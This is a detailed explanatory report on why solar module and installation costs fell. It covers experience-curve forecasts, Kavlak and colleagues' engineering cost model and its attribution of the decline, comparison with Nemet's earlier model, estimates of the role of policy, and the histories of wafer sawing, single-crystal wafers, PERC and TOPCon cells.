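People who forecast solar costs by judgement generally expected much slower progress. Nemet's lecture slides describe solar as having become cheap "beyond expectations", and compare its price with the "most optimistic prediction by most optimistic expert". According to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Meng and co-workers (2021) compared the two approaches across energy technologies and found that experience-curve models had outperformed expert surveys.

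One survey did better. Curtright and co-workers (2008) asked experts how likely solar modules were to cost less than $0.30 per watt by 2030. Farmer and Lafond found the answers broadly comparable with their own model, whose parameters imply a probability of about 75%. Module prices had fallen below $0.30 per watt by 2023.

Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three. Experts had expected those costs not to rise, and they had also expected solar costs to fall more slowly than they did. In both cases they seem to have given too little weight to the existing trend, though two examples can't establish this.

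Experts may do better when asked about a technology's characteristics. Sievert and co-workers (2024) asked them to rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customizing, then used the ratings to choose a likely learning rate. For onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, 83% to 100% of the projected cost range overlapped with actual costs.

Energy agencies made a related mistake about deployment. Lafond and colleagues mention that academic and professional forecasts, including one by the International Energy Agency in 2014, generally assumed that solar growth would slow because sunlight is intermittent and storage is difficult. In 2021 the agency raised its growth forecast for wind and solar "by another 25%", according to a Carbon Brief headline cited in *A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball* (2021).

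A model with the right learning rate will still overestimate future costs if it underestimates deployment. At 37% annual growth, cumulative production doubles about 4.5 times in ten years, and a 23% learning rate cuts the price by 70%. A model that assumes only two doublings would predict a 41% fall.

Integrated assessment models, which link the economy, the energy system and the climate, had the same bias. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses them widely in its reports. Baumgärtner and Farmer write that the models' past projections substantially overestimated renewable costs, while time-series forecasts did quite well. They cite Way, Ives, Mealy and Farmer's *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022) for the performance of the time-series forecasts.

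Baumgärtner and Farmer also examined about 570 scenarios from 13 of these models in the database for the IPCC's latest assessment. About 85% of the scenarios had solar investment costs in 2040 above the median of Baumgärtner and Farmer's own forecast, and none was below its 15th percentile. Several scenarios projected less solar capacity in 2040 than already exists. Correcting the starting costs, many of which were out of date, removed most of the cost difference, so the modellers had apparently assumed a reasonable rate of decline.

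That comparison is between two sets of forecasts, and nobody knows yet which will be closer to actual 2040 costs. *Clean technology cost projections*, a compilation of cost data, also describes many projections as still too pessimistic, particularly for solar and batteries.

### Separate forecasts for panels and installation

In the newest use of the method, Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of solar and wind electricity into components and forecast each one separately. Since 1990, solar module costs and the other costs of building a solar plant have both fallen about 12% a year. Wind turbine costs have fallen about 4% a year, but the other costs of a wind farm haven't fallen.

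If these trends continue, solar electricity will cost about 0.8 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2050, while wind will cost 4.3 cents and gradually approach a floor of 3.5 cents. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that wind turbines became cheaper partly by getting bigger, which made them harder to install. The physical form of solar panels, by contrast, has hardly changed.

The solar forecast depends on whether time or experience reduces costs. At current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so deployment growth has to slow. Under Wright's law, which ties costs to experience, solar electricity in 2050 would then cost 1.2 to 1.5 cents instead of 0.8 cents.

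Baumgärtner and Farmer tested how well their model predicts differences between countries. For solar installation costs, two-year forecasts of each country's deviation from the world average had a correlation of about 0.78 with the actual deviations. For the worldwide trends, they relied on the earlier hindcasts instead of running a new test, because two short series would show very little.

### What good forecasts show about paradigms

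If progress usually slows as a technology matures, as an S-curve implies, a forecast that extends the recent trend should be too optimistic, especially over long horizons. In their hindcasts, Farmer and Lafond did find that progress was slightly slower than forecast at long horizons. But the bias wasn't statistically significant for horizons of up to 11 years, and beyond that they had fewer technologies to test.

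They also varied the number of past years used to fit the trend. Forecasts kept getting more accurate as they lengthened this window from 4 yearly changes to 16, roughly as they would if rates of progress were constant. If the rates changed a lot as technologies aged, old data should eventually have made forecasts worse, so this is evidence against a typical technology flattening out within a couple of decades.

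The hindcasts follow the cost of a product, whatever process makes it, so they aren't evidence that each technology stayed within one paradigm. The dataset includes phthalic anhydride, whose cost fell by about 8% a year for 18 years, even though the MIT OpenCourseWare slides use one process for making it as their example of a technology that stopped improving. The transistor series also combines very different devices. Nagy and colleagues point out that a transistor in a modern chip may perform quite differently from an early stand-alone one.

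Using a single curve for all solar modules also assumes that know-how carries over between types of module. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment for splitting water into hydrogen and oxygen, shows that forecasts with the same learning rate can differ greatly depending on whether experience with one variant of a technology lowers the cost of others.

Suppose solar manufacturers have made 1,000 gigawatts of modules, including 10 gigawatts with a new cell architecture, and then make 630 more, all of the new type. If all their experience carries over to the new type, the relevant cumulative production grows by 0.7 of a doubling, and a 23% learning rate cuts the price by 17%. If only experience with the new type counts, cumulative production doubles six times, and the same learning rate cuts the price by 79%. Fitting one curve to the whole industry assumes the first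 case, so the fit can't show whether experience carries over between silicon cell architectures, or between silicon and thin film.

The samples also favour technologies that improved steadily. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten consecutive years of cost and production data, which a product that failed early would be unlikely to have. Lafond and colleagues took their series mainly from published experience curves and warn that their sample is strongly biased. Many of the series are for chemicals and come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so they don't cover what happened to those costs afterwards.

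Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. They made this selection using the full records, which a forecaster at the time wouldn't have had. They report that their main results don't depend much on which series they include, but all of these tests apply only to technologies that improved over the period.

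Coal-fired electricity, which isn't among the 66, shows that a long decline in cost can reverse. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) traces its costs in the United States back to 1882. The cost of building a plant fell from 1902 to 1970, then rose for twenty years, at least partly because of pollution controls. Extending the trend in 1970 would have given the wrong direction, despite almost seven decades of data.

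The efficiency of American coal plants followed something closer to an S-curve. It rose from less than 3% to more than 30% over about eighty years, then stayed at 32% to 34% for the next fifty. Engineers could have raised it further with hotter, higher-pressure steam, but the gains were shrinking and required more expensive materials. European and Japanese plants kept improving during those years, so the American plateau reflected cost as well as physics.

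## Engineering models that divide the cost decline among its causes

To find out why solar modules became cheaper, researchers build engineering models that calculate a module's cost from quantities such as wafer thickness and the price of polysilicon, then estimate how much each quantity contributed to the decline. Kavlak and colleagues built the main model of this kind and applied it to 1980, 2001 and 2012.

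### The cost equation

The model divides module cost into silicon, other materials (such as glass, frames, silver paste and sawing wire) and the running costs of the factory. With some symbols changed to avoid clashes with earlier formulas, the cost per watt is

C = [α ÷ (G × A × η × y)] × [A × v × d × p + A × m + f × (K ÷ K₀)^(−s)].

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C | module cost in dollars per watt |
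| α | share of the module's area that cells cover, about 0.9 |
| G | power of the test light, 0.1 watts per square centimetre |
| A | area of one wafer |
| η | module efficiency |
| y | yield, the share of production that survives to be sold |
| v | silicon usage: wafer thickness divided by the share of the ingot that ends up in wafers |
| d | density of silicon, 2.33 grams per cubic centimetre |
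| p | price of polysilicon per gram |
| m | cost of the other materials per square centimetre of wafer |
| f | running costs per wafer in a factory of the reference size |
| K | factory output in modules per year |
| K₀ | the reference size, the yearly output of a 1,000-megawatt factory in 2012 |
| s | scaling exponent, 0.27 |

The second bracket adds up the three kinds of cost for one wafer. The first converts that total into cost per watt and accounts for the cost of wafers, cells and modules that break or fail.

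Wafer area cancels out of both materials terms, because a wafer twice as large needs twice as much silicon and glass but also delivers twice the power. Larger wafers therefore save money in this model only by spreading running costs over more watts. Higher efficiency and yield reduce all three kinds of cost.

| Dollars per watt (2015 dollars) | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 10.88 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
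| Other materials | 9.17 | 1.19 | 0.56 |
| Running costs | 9.01 | 2.33 | 0.38 |
| Total | 29.07 | 4.08 | 1.08 |

Only the silicon row comes directly from data on quantities and prices. For the other materials, Kavlak and colleagues took the share of materials in total cost from earlier publications and subtracted the silicon. They then set f for 1980 and 2001 so that running costs made up the rest. The variables m and f are therefore partly residuals, so they include errors from elsewhere in the data.

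### Dividing up the fall

The equation gives the total change in cost when all the variables change, but not each variable's share of it. Efficiency rose from 8% to 13% between 1980 and 2001. If that had happened first, with everything else as it was in 1980, it would have cut the cost from $29.07 to $17.89 per watt, saving $11.18. If it had happened last, after all the other improvements, it would have cut the cost from $6.63 to $4.08, saving only $2.55. The changes happened together, so there is no single correct figure for how much the efficiency gain saved.

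Kavlak and colleagues resolve this by treating the period as a long series of tiny steps. In each step the order of changes hardly matters, and each variable gets credit for what it saves at the costs of that moment. Since they have data for only three dates, they approximate the sum of these steps. The contribution of a variable z that changes from z₁ to z₂ is

ΔC(z) = Σ Lᵢ × ln[gᵢ(z₂) ÷ gᵢ(z₁)],

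where the sum runs over the three cost components and gᵢ(z) is the factor through which z enters component i. For efficiency this factor is 1 ÷ η in every component. Lᵢ is a representative value of the component during the period:

Lᵢ = (Cᵢ₂ − Cᵢ₁) ÷ (ln Cᵢ₂ − ln Cᵢ₁),

where Cᵢ₁ and Cᵢ₂ are the component's values at the start and end. This is the average a component would have had if it had fallen by a constant percentage each year. It also makes the contributions of all the variables add up exactly to the total change.

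For 1980 to 2001, the representative values are $3.48 for silicon, $3.91 for other materials and $4.94 for running costs, which sum to $12.33. The efficiency gain contributes

12.33 × ln(13 ÷ 8) = 12.33 × 0.486 ≈ $6.0 per watt,

or 24% of the $25 fall.

The 24% comes from dividing the decline among changes that multiplied one another's effects, so it isn't the share of the decline that would have disappeared without the efficiency gain. At 8% efficiency, a module in 2001 would have cost $6.63, which is 63% more than it did, but about 90% of the dollar decline would still have happened.

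### Efficiency, materials and factory size

The table shows the results for both periods. The last column, which isn't in the original study, shows each variable's share of the fall in the logarithm of cost.

| Share of the decline | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | 1980–2012, dollars | 1980–2012, log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 24% | 12% | 23% | 19% |
| Cost of other materials | 22% | 14% | 21% | 19% |
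| Silicon price | 18% | 3% | 16% | 12% |
| Silicon usage | 15% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Wafer area | 11% | 16% | 11% | 13% |
| Plant size | 8% | 36% | 11% | 19% |
| Yield | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Base running costs (f) | −5% | 4% | −4% | −1% |

No variable accounts for as much as a quarter of the decline over the whole period, and six account for more than 10% each. In MIT News' *Explaining the plummeting cost of solar power*, Jessika Trancik, the study's senior author, pointed to the value of having "many different 'knobs' to turn". An industry with more ways to cut costs is less likely to run out of them quickly.

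The dollar shares for 1980 to 2012 mostly reflect the years before 2001, when $25 of the $28 fall occurred. Modules were expensive then, so a small percentage saving was worth a lot of money. Costs fell faster in percentage terms after 2001, at about 11% a year compared with 9% before. Percentages are more useful for judging whether progress can continue, because halving the cost from $1.08 to $0.54 matters as much to the trend as halving it from $29 to $14.50.

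Efficiency rose by a factor of 1.9 and cost fell by a factor of 26.9, so efficiency's share of the decline on a log scale is ln 1.9 ÷ ln 26.9, or about 20%. The other variables affect only some components or change them by different amounts, so the last column instead averages the shares from the two periods, weighted by how much the logarithm of cost fell in each (60% for the first period and 40% for the second). This method gives 19% for efficiency, close to the 20% calculated directly.

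The biggest change is in the share for plant size, which rises from 11% to 19%, equal to the shares for efficiency and other materials. Its contribution came late. A typical factory made about 17,000 modules a year in 1980, 81,000 in 2001 and 3.35 million in 2012. By the same attribution formula, factory growth after 2001 saved $1.08 per watt, out of a total fall of $3.00.

Other savings had become less important by then. Efficiency rose by only about a sixth between 2001 and 2012, and silicon was already a small part of the cost. Polysilicon was cheaper in 2012 than in 2001, despite the shortage in between.

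These results limit how much of the cost decline new cell designs could explain. The model has no separate variable for cell design, so a new design would appear mainly as higher efficiency. If every efficiency gain since 1980 had required a new design, and none of those gains had occurred, the 2012 module would have cost $2.05 per watt instead of $1.08, still 93% less than in 1980. This calculation assumes that the other improvements would have happened anyway, which may not be entirely true. For example, manufacturers made wafers thinner partly to raise efficiency, and new designs may also have changed which materials they needed.

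### How reliable the shares are

Some of the data are weak, especially for 1980. The $29.07 starting cost is the average of two estimates, $22 and $36. The $36 figure is an average for modules that cost between $14 and $56 per watt. Estimates of the 1980 polysilicon price range from $66 to $162 per kilogram.

Kavlak and colleagues varied each input and found that the overall results were fairly stable. The results were most sensitive to efficiency, wafer area and the share of materials in total cost. In some of these tests, the cost of other materials replaced efficiency as the largest cause.

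The importance of factory size after 2001 is less certain than the table suggests. The exponent of 0.27 is the midpoint of a range from 0.14 to 0.41. Kavlak and colleagues derived this range from a 1997 comparison between a 10-megawatt factory and a potential 100-megawatt one, and applied the midpoint to factories ten times larger. The plant-size contribution is proportional to the exponent, so the range implies that factory size accounted for 19% to 55% of the decline after 2001. The size of a typical 2012 factory is also uncertain. One source gives an average of about 1,100 megawatts for eleven companies, while another gives a global average of 400. Using 400 would lower the plant-size share from 36% to about 27%.

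Changing the exponent for plant size would shift part of the cost decline between plant size and base running costs, because the model adjusts base running costs so that the contributions match the total. Together, the two account for 40% of the decline after 2001 whatever the exponent. It is fairly clear that factories became much cheaper to run per module, but less clear that their larger size was the reason.

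The shares also depend on the choice of dates. Kavlak and colleagues added the results for the two periods to get the overall shares. If they had applied the same formula directly from 1980 to 2012, without the 2001 data, efficiency's share of the dollar decline would have been 19% instead of 23%.

### Why an earlier model gave a different answer

*Technical Change in Photovoltaics and the Applicability of the Learning Curve Model* (Nemet, 2005) had already divided the decline in a similar way. Its model changes one variable at a time, year by year, and calculates the effect on the previous year's cost. Nemet used average selling prices in place of costs. A journal version followed in 2006.

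| Share of the decline, 1980–2001 | Nemet | Kavlak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Plant size | 43% | 8% |
| Efficiency | 30% | 24% |
| Silicon price | 12% | 18% |
| Silicon usage | 3% | 15% |
| Wafer area | 3% | 11% |
| Yield | 2% | 7% |
| Cost of other materials | not included | 22% |
| Switch to many-crystal wafers | 2% | not included |
| Unexplained, or base running costs | 5% | −5% |

The two models roughly agree about efficiency but differ fivefold on plant size. Three choices account for almost all of this gap.

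Nemet applied economies of scale to the entire cost of a module, whereas Kavlak and colleagues applied them only to running costs, about 40% of the total over the period. This difference alone would make his estimate of the savings from scale about two and a half times as large as theirs. His scaling exponent of 0.18 is only two-thirds of theirs, which partly offsets the difference.

The models also use different figures for how much factories grew. In Nemet's model, the average factory grows from 0.125 to 14 megawatts a year, a factor of 112. Kavlak and colleagues start from 1 megawatt and count modules instead of watts, which gives a factor of only 4.7. They count modules because a factory's output in watts also rises when modules become more efficient or use larger wafers, and their model already counts those changes separately. On a logarithmic scale, the growth in Nemet's data is about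 three times as large, mostly because the starting factory is smaller.

Together, the three effects make a factor of five (2.5 × ⅔ × 3), which matches the gap. Counting modules and limiting economies of scale to running costs both seem like improvements. The starting plant size is a question of fact, and if Nemet was right about it, the plant-size share in the newer model would rise from 8% to about 19%.

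The disagreement over materials has a similar explanation. Nemet left out glass, frames and other non-silicon materials because he considered them far cheaper than silicon, while Kavlak and colleagues put them at almost a third of the 1980 cost. He also assumed that a watt of module needed 28 grams of silicon at the start of the period, much less than the newer model implies, so using less silicon could save only a little in his model. He attributed the silicon savings to thinner wafers and narrower saw cuts, while the newer model also includes silicon left in the crucible.

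Nemet's model does much worse for 1975 to 1979. Prices fell by about $49 per watt in those years, in 2002 dollars, and the model leaves $27 of that unexplained. He attributes much of the gap to a shift in the market from satellites to buyers on the ground. Satellites' share of the market fell from 96% in 1974 to 36% in 1979.

Satellite panels cost more than twice as much as ground panels, partly because they had to be compact and run for twenty years without maintenance. Ground panels in the mid-1970s lasted only six months to two years on average. Nemet estimates that the shift from satellite to ground panels accounts for about $22 of the unexplained fall, though some of the price difference may have reflected what satellite operators were willing to pay. The price fall in the first few years of the long record therefore partly reflects a change in product.

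### Research, scale and learning

The variables describe what changed in the module and the factory, but not why. Kavlak and colleagues therefore assign each variable to one of three broader causes. They count an improvement as research and development (R&D) if it needed a laboratory or a non-routine activity such as an experimental production line. Learning-by-doing covers small improvements from repeating routine manufacturing. Economies of scale come from larger factories and buying or producing materials in bulk.

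Under these definitions, efficiency, wafer area and silicon usage count as R&D, yield counts as learning-by-doing, and plant size counts as scale. The cost of other materials counts half as R&D and half as scale. The falling price of silicon counts as a benefit from the semiconductor industry before 2001 and as scale afterwards, when polysilicon producers expanded to serve solar customers.

In this model, R&D accounts for 59% of the cost decline from 1980 to 2012, scale for 22% and learning-by-doing for 7%. The remaining 12% or so is the combined effect of cheaper silicon from the semiconductor industry and the change in base running costs. Before 2001, R&D contributed much more than any other cause. For 2001 to 2012, the shares add up to 43% for R&D and 46% for scale.

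The small share for learning-by-doing depends heavily on how the variables are classified. Kavlak and colleagues tested two alternatives. One splits wafer area and silicon usage equally between R&D and learning, and the other moves the cost of other materials entirely to R&D or to scale. Across these cases, the R&D share ranges from about 35% to 70%, scale from 12% to 33%, and learning from 7% to 20%. R&D remains the largest cause over the whole period.

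Nemet classified the same variables differently from Kavlak and colleagues. He considered yield, wafer size and silicon usage to be strongly influenced by learning, and concluded that learning mattered little only because these variables had small effects in his model. Kavlak and colleagues found much larger effects but assigned most of them to R&D. If we combine their estimates with his classification, learning-by-doing and R&D each account for about a third of the decline. Both studies report a minor role for learning, but for incompatible reasons, so their agreement is weak evidence that the role was minor.

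The case for attributing efficiency gains to R&D is stronger. Nemet counts 16 advances in record laboratory cell efficiency after 1980. Companies that made commercial cells produced only six of them, while universities and government programmes, which manufactured almost nothing, produced the other ten. However, these were laboratory records, and manufacturing experience may have helped companies turn laboratory designs into commercial modules.

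The R&D category includes larger crystals and thinner wafers, so a large R&D share doesn't mean that progress needed new paradigms. A small learning share is consistent with Wright's law, because growing production also pays for larger factories and more research.

Kavlak and colleagues estimate that developments in other industries accounted for at most 23% of the cost decline, mainly through cheaper silicon and the ability to make larger wafers.

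### The share due to government policy

Governments have both funded solar research and expanded the market through subsidies and purchase requirements. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies of the second kind were responsible for about 60% of the cost decline from 1980 to 2012. They reach this figure by adding all of the scale share, all of the learning share and half of the R&D share:

22% + 7% + (59% ÷ 2) ≈ 59%.

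Half of R&D's contribution is counted as private research, on the assumption that companies did it because policy had created a market. The other half, about 30% of the cost decline, is publicly funded research.

The classification of variables doesn't change the estimate much. The alternative cases attribute roughly 53% to 70% of the cost decline to policy, because moving an improvement from R&D to learning or scale changes only whether half or all of it is attributed to policy. Even if private R&D had achieved nothing, policy would still account for about 29% through scale and learning.

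The equal split of R&D is less certain. It relies on spending figures that only partly match the subject and period, including figures for worldwide solar research in the mid-2010s and for American research on all kinds of energy from 1980 to 2003. It also assumes that a dollar of private research reduced costs as much as a dollar of public research.

A more serious problem is that the calculation credits policy with the entire effect of market growth. Some customers, such as telephone companies with remote equipment and operators of navigation buoys, would have bought panels without a subsidy. The American government bought only about a third of the panels sold for use on the ground in 1976, according to figures that Nemet cites. A proper estimate would compare the actual market with one that had no such policies, but the model doesn't make this comparison. The 60% is better read as the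 share of the decline that came through market growth, which policy strongly encouraged in several countries.

### After 2012

Kavlak and colleagues also used their equation to estimate future costs. In one scenario, they assumed 25% improvements in each of efficiency, wafer area, silicon usage, silicon price, other materials and base running costs, along with a yield of 100% and factories ten times larger. The estimated cost fell to 44% of its 2012 level, or about $0.48 per watt. They warned that yield was already close to its limit and that factories might not keep growing, and recommended public research into other semiconductors in case silicon stopped improving.

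The actual decline went much further. The average selling price in 2024 was $0.13, or about $0.10 in 2015 dollars. Raising the 2012 module's efficiency to 22% would have cut its cost only to $0.75, and free silicon would have cut it to $0.65. To reach the 2024 price, the combined cost per square metre of other materials and factory operation had to fall at least fivefold, even if manufacturers were selling at a loss of a cent or two. Most of the later decline therefore came from the two parts of the cost that have the least detail in the model.

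In *Mechanisms of hardware and soft technology evolution* (2023), Klemun, Kavlak and colleagues extended the method to complete solar installations, including mounting, wiring, permits and labour. Their analysis runs to 2017. It distinguishes soft costs, such as the cost of design and installation work, from soft technology, the methods used to do that work. More efficient panels are a hardware improvement, but they also reduce the soft cost of installation labour because crews mount fewer panels for the same power.

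Soft technology contributed only 10% to 15% of the decline in installation costs since 1980, according to MIT News' *To improve solar and other clean energy tech, look beyond hardware*. Module efficiency contributed 17%, and about 40% of that came through lower soft costs. This helps explain why the other costs of a solar plant fell about as fast as module costs, as Baumgärtner and Farmer found, even though installation methods improved slowly.

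Klemun and colleagues also found that hardware improvements spread through global trade, while better installation methods were less likely to cross borders. Soft costs in Germany are about half those in the United States, and now make up 35% to 64% of the cost of an installation. As panels become a smaller part of the total cost, improving them further saves less per installation.

All of these models attribute the cost decline only to variables such as efficiency and silicon usage, each of which reflects the effects of many separate inventions. In *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs*, Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues add qualitative evidence to the cost model to relate specific innovations to changes in cost.

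## Histories of individual innovations, and whether silicon stayed one technology

Kavlak and colleagues listed 81 innovations that have affected the cost of home solar systems since 1970. About half concern the module, and the rest the inverter, mounting, wiring, permits and installation work. They counted a new idea as an innovation only if it succeeded commercially and improved the technology's performance.

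Kavlak and colleagues searched papers and technical reports for each variable in the cost equation, such as wafer area or yield. They kept any innovation that had changed at least one variable, whatever its inventors intended. In 2018 they asked several industry experts whether the list covered the most important innovations. Their table also includes 49 causes of cost change that they don't regard as innovations, such as bulk discounts, wage changes and learning through repetition.

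They sorted the innovations into ten types, and one innovation can belong to several. The types are better materials, redesigned components, prefabrication, changes to how a whole system fits together, new tools, new processes, automation, digitalization, standardization and legal change. Module innovations mostly combined materials, tools and processes. Innovations in the rest of the system more often involved redesigned or prefabricated components and, after 2010, faster permits.

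### Borrowed ideas and the problem of counting them

Kavlak and colleagues traced each innovation to the first industry that had used it by following citations in papers and patents. Many of the module innovations came from semiconductor manufacturing, including Czochralski growth (drawing a single crystal out of molten silicon) and the furnaces that diffuse phosphorus into wafers. Others came from electronics and metallurgy. The solar industry itself developed some, such as modules made from cells cut in half.

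Methods borrowed from other industries usually needed more work. Cell makers took the idea of printing metal contacts from electronic circuit manufacturers, but most of the pastes available in the 1970s and 1980s didn't suit a silicon surface, so solar researchers had to develop new ones. Makers of optical equipment already knew how to reduce reflection from glass, but their coatings didn't have to survive decades of weather, as those on solar panels do.

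The number of borrowed ideas doesn't show how much of the cost decline other industries caused. Kavlak and colleagues write that their data can't settle this, and they avoid basing their main conclusions on any of the counts. Innovations differ in how much they reduce costs, and deciding which ones are important enough to list is partly subjective. Some entries also combine many smaller advances. Czochralski growth, for example, is one entry, but it includes using seed crystals to set the crystal's orientation and optical sensors to control its diameter. Listing these separately would raise the total.

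Most module innovations on the list date from the 1970s and 1980s, and costs kept falling for decades afterwards. The histories of individual innovations give some support to the idea that the industry spent those decades refining early ideas. The dates on the list are weak evidence for it, because the experts reviewed the list before most of the recent changes in cell design, and researchers have had longer to write about old innovations.

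### Two changes of saw

Kavlak and colleagues used their cost equation to estimate how much the wire saw reduced module costs. Around 1980, manufacturers cut wafers with an internal diameter saw, a ring-shaped blade with its cutting edge on the inside. The wire saw, which arrived during the 1980s, wasted less silicon and worked faster. They assumed that it reduced silicon usage by 44% and raised the number of modules a factory could make by 30%. At 1980 costs, the silicon saving is worth $4.66 per watt and the extra output $0.62, which together reduce the module cost from about $29 to $24 per watt.

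An 18% cut is large for one machine. On an experience curve with a 26% learning rate, a cut that size takes about two-thirds of a doubling in cumulative production. But the estimate uses 1980 prices for the whole saving, and silicon was extremely expensive that year. In their 2018 cost model, all reductions in silicon usage from 1980 to 2001 contributed only about $3.80 to the cost decline. At the model's representative silicon cost for that period, a 44% reduction in usage is worth about $2.

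Manufacturers didn't get the full benefit immediately either. Early wire saws cut thin wafers slowly, and workers had trouble handling the wafers without breaking them. The wire, slurry and glue also cost more than the older saw's supplies until the mid-1990s. Engineers gradually solved these problems by adjusting the wire's speed and tension and the composition of the slurry, so much of the eventual saving came from improving the wire saw after its introduction.

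During the 2010s manufacturers changed saws again, from slurry to diamond wire. The change also affected the next stage of production, in which cell makers etch each wafer to remove saw damage and roughen its surface so that it reflects less light. According to ITRPV, rapid improvements in these chemical treatments made the switch possible.

In 2025, diamond wire saws turned about 49 micrometres of crystal into dust for each wafer they cut. With 140-micrometre wafers, this wastes about a quarter of the silicon being sliced. In 2012, manufacturers used about 400 micrometres of silicon for every 180-micrometre wafer, but that figure includes losses in the crucible and in trimming the ingot, so better sawing doesn't account for the whole improvement.

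The direct saving from diamond wire was probably modest. Silicon made up 14 cents of a module's $1.08 cost per watt in 2012. If diamond wire alone had halved silicon usage, it would have saved 7 cents per watt, or 6% to 7% of the module's cost. At 2024 polysilicon prices, the same reduction would have saved only about a cent. Diamond wire may have mattered more by affecting the choice of crystal.

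### The return to single crystals

Solar manufacturers began moving from single-crystal wafers to cast wafers made of many crystals in the 1980s, and later moved back. Casting is cheaper, and its square blocks yield square wafers that fill a panel without gaps, whereas wafers from round single-crystal ingots had cut-off corners. Single crystals have fewer defects, but they pick up more oxygen as they grow. Under light, this oxygen forms a defect with the boron in the wafer, and the cell loses some efficiency soon after installation.

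In *Historical market projections and the future of silicon solar cells*, Vicari Stefani, Kim and colleagues compare market shares with the forecasts in a decade of industry roadmaps. Cast wafers had more than 60% of the market in 2012 and gained share until 2015. By 2022 they had about 3%, although earlier roadmaps had predicted between 10% and 45% for that year. According to Fraunhofer ISE, their production had fallen to zero by 2024.

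Vicari Stefani and colleagues attribute the reversal to several changes that reinforced one another. Better crystal growth and diamond wire made single-crystal wafers cheaper, and researchers found practical ways to prevent the boron-oxygen defect. One was to replace the boron with gallium, which Fraunhofer ISE had shown in 1999 would avoid the defect.

Meanwhile, manufacturers were adopting a new cell architecture called PERC, which lost less current at the surfaces of the wafer, so the quality of the crystal inside had a larger effect on efficiency. PERC production also introduced extra hydrogen into the wafer, which repaired some defects but caused a new kind of degradation in warm, sunlit cells. In early reports, cells lost up to 16% of their efficiency, and cast wafers degraded most.

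Laboratory efficiency records, which Fraunhofer ISE lists as 27.4% for single-crystal cells and 24.4% for multicrystalline cells, give a rough idea of how much the crystal matters. At equal cost per square metre, moving from the lower efficiency to the higher would cut cost per watt by 11%. The comparison is imperfect because researchers had less reason to keep improving multicrystalline cells once factories stopped using them. It is also hard to separate the crystal's contribution from PERC's, since each made the other more valuable.

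### From Al-BSF to PERC

The first mainstream commercial cells used an architecture called aluminium back surface field (Al-BSF). ACAP, an Australian photovoltaics research centre, describes it as dominant from 1975 to 2018. Aluminium covers the entire back of an Al-BSF cell. Where the metal touches the silicon, many of the electrons freed by light fall back into place before the contacts can collect them. This process, called recombination, severely limits the cell's efficiency.

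The passivated emitter and rear cell (PERC) has an insulating layer between the silicon and most of the aluminium. The metal touches the silicon only through small openings in this layer, so less current is lost at the back. *PERC Solar Cells*, an online manufacturing guide, calls this a "small change". An Al-BSF production line needs essentially two more steps to make PERC cells, one to deposit the insulating layer and one to make the openings.

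Researchers built PERC cells in the laboratory decades before factories did. The table draws on what PERC's inventor, Martin Green, recalled in a Physics World interview, and on a history by Lohmüller, Lohmüller and colleagues (2024), *Review and Highlights of More Than 30 Years Research on Ever Improving PERC technology*. The market shares for 2016 and 2022 come from Dullweber and Schmidt (2016), *Industrial Silicon Solar Cells Applying the Passivated Emitter and Rear Cell (PERC) Concept*, and from the Millennium Technology Prize's *Passivated Emitter and Rear Cell (PERC)*. The 2025 share comes from ITRPV.

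| Year | Stage of PERC's development |
|---|---|
| 1983 | Green's first drawing |
| 1984 | First laboratory prototypes |
| 1989 | First publication, with a 22.8% efficient cell |
| 2011 | Pilot production lines |
| 2012 | Start of volume production |
| 2016 | 10% of cells produced worldwide |
| 2018 | Majority of cells |
| 2022 | Almost 90% of the market |
| 2025 | About 14% of the market |

PERC took 28 years to get from prototype to volume production and another six to account for most of the market. TOPCon overtook it six years after that.

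The long delay was due to the difficulty of making PERC cells cheaply, not to poor performance in the laboratory. By 1989, PERC had already beaten the 20.3% efficiency of the best Al-BSF cell, which was made in 2017. Fraunhofer ISE's 1993 version of PERC took 35 steps, and researchers patterned the contacts with photolithography, a slow and expensive method from the chip industry. Around 2000 they found that a laser could make the openings instead. In 2009 they demonstrated a fast way to deposit aluminium oxide, which became a standard insulating layer.

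The front of the cell also had to improve before a better back was worth paying for. The idea behind PERC was already decades old when it became viable in industry. According to Lohmüller and colleagues, that happened once narrower printed contacts, better silver pastes and other changes had reduced the losses at the front. They also credit diamond wire and gallium with making good single-crystal wafers affordable.

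### TOPCon and the designs that factories passed over

PERC cells still lose current where metal touches silicon. TOPCon, the tunnel oxide passivated contact cell, reduces this loss by placing an extremely thin layer of oxide and a layer of polysilicon between the wafer and its rear contacts. Electrons can pass through the oxide, but fewer recombine there. TOPCon manufacturers also start with n-type wafers, which contain phosphorus, and diffuse boron into the front, whereas PERC manufacturers use p-type wafers, which contain boron or gallium.

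Lohmüller and colleagues describe TOPCon as a hybrid, with a front like PERC's and a new back. Factories could therefore keep many of their processes and much of their equipment. The transition was faster than analysts expected. Using data up to 2023, Vicari Stefani and colleagues suggested that TOPCon's share might approach 60% within a decade, or possibly sooner. N-type wafers, most of them for TOPCon, had about 82% of the market in 2025.

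Heterojunction cells were another possible successor to PERC. Their makers deposit thin films of non-crystalline silicon on both sides of the wafer and attach the contacts at about 200 °C, whereas PERC and TOPCon contacts need well over 600 °C. When Vicari Stefani and colleagues wrote, a heterojunction cell held the efficiency record for ordinary silicon cells, at 26.8%. Industry roadmaps repeatedly predicted rapid growth for heterojunction cells, but it didn't happen.

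Cost and familiarity both favoured TOPCon. In 2022 a heterojunction factory cost about 360 million yuan per gigawatt of yearly capacity, compared with 190 million for TOPCon and 150 million for PERC. Spread over five years of full production, the gap between heterojunction and TOPCon is about half a US cent per watt, which is large for modules that sell for 9 cents per watt. Heterojunction also required more silver, as well as indium, a scarce metal, and its modules were no more efficient than the best TOPCon ones.

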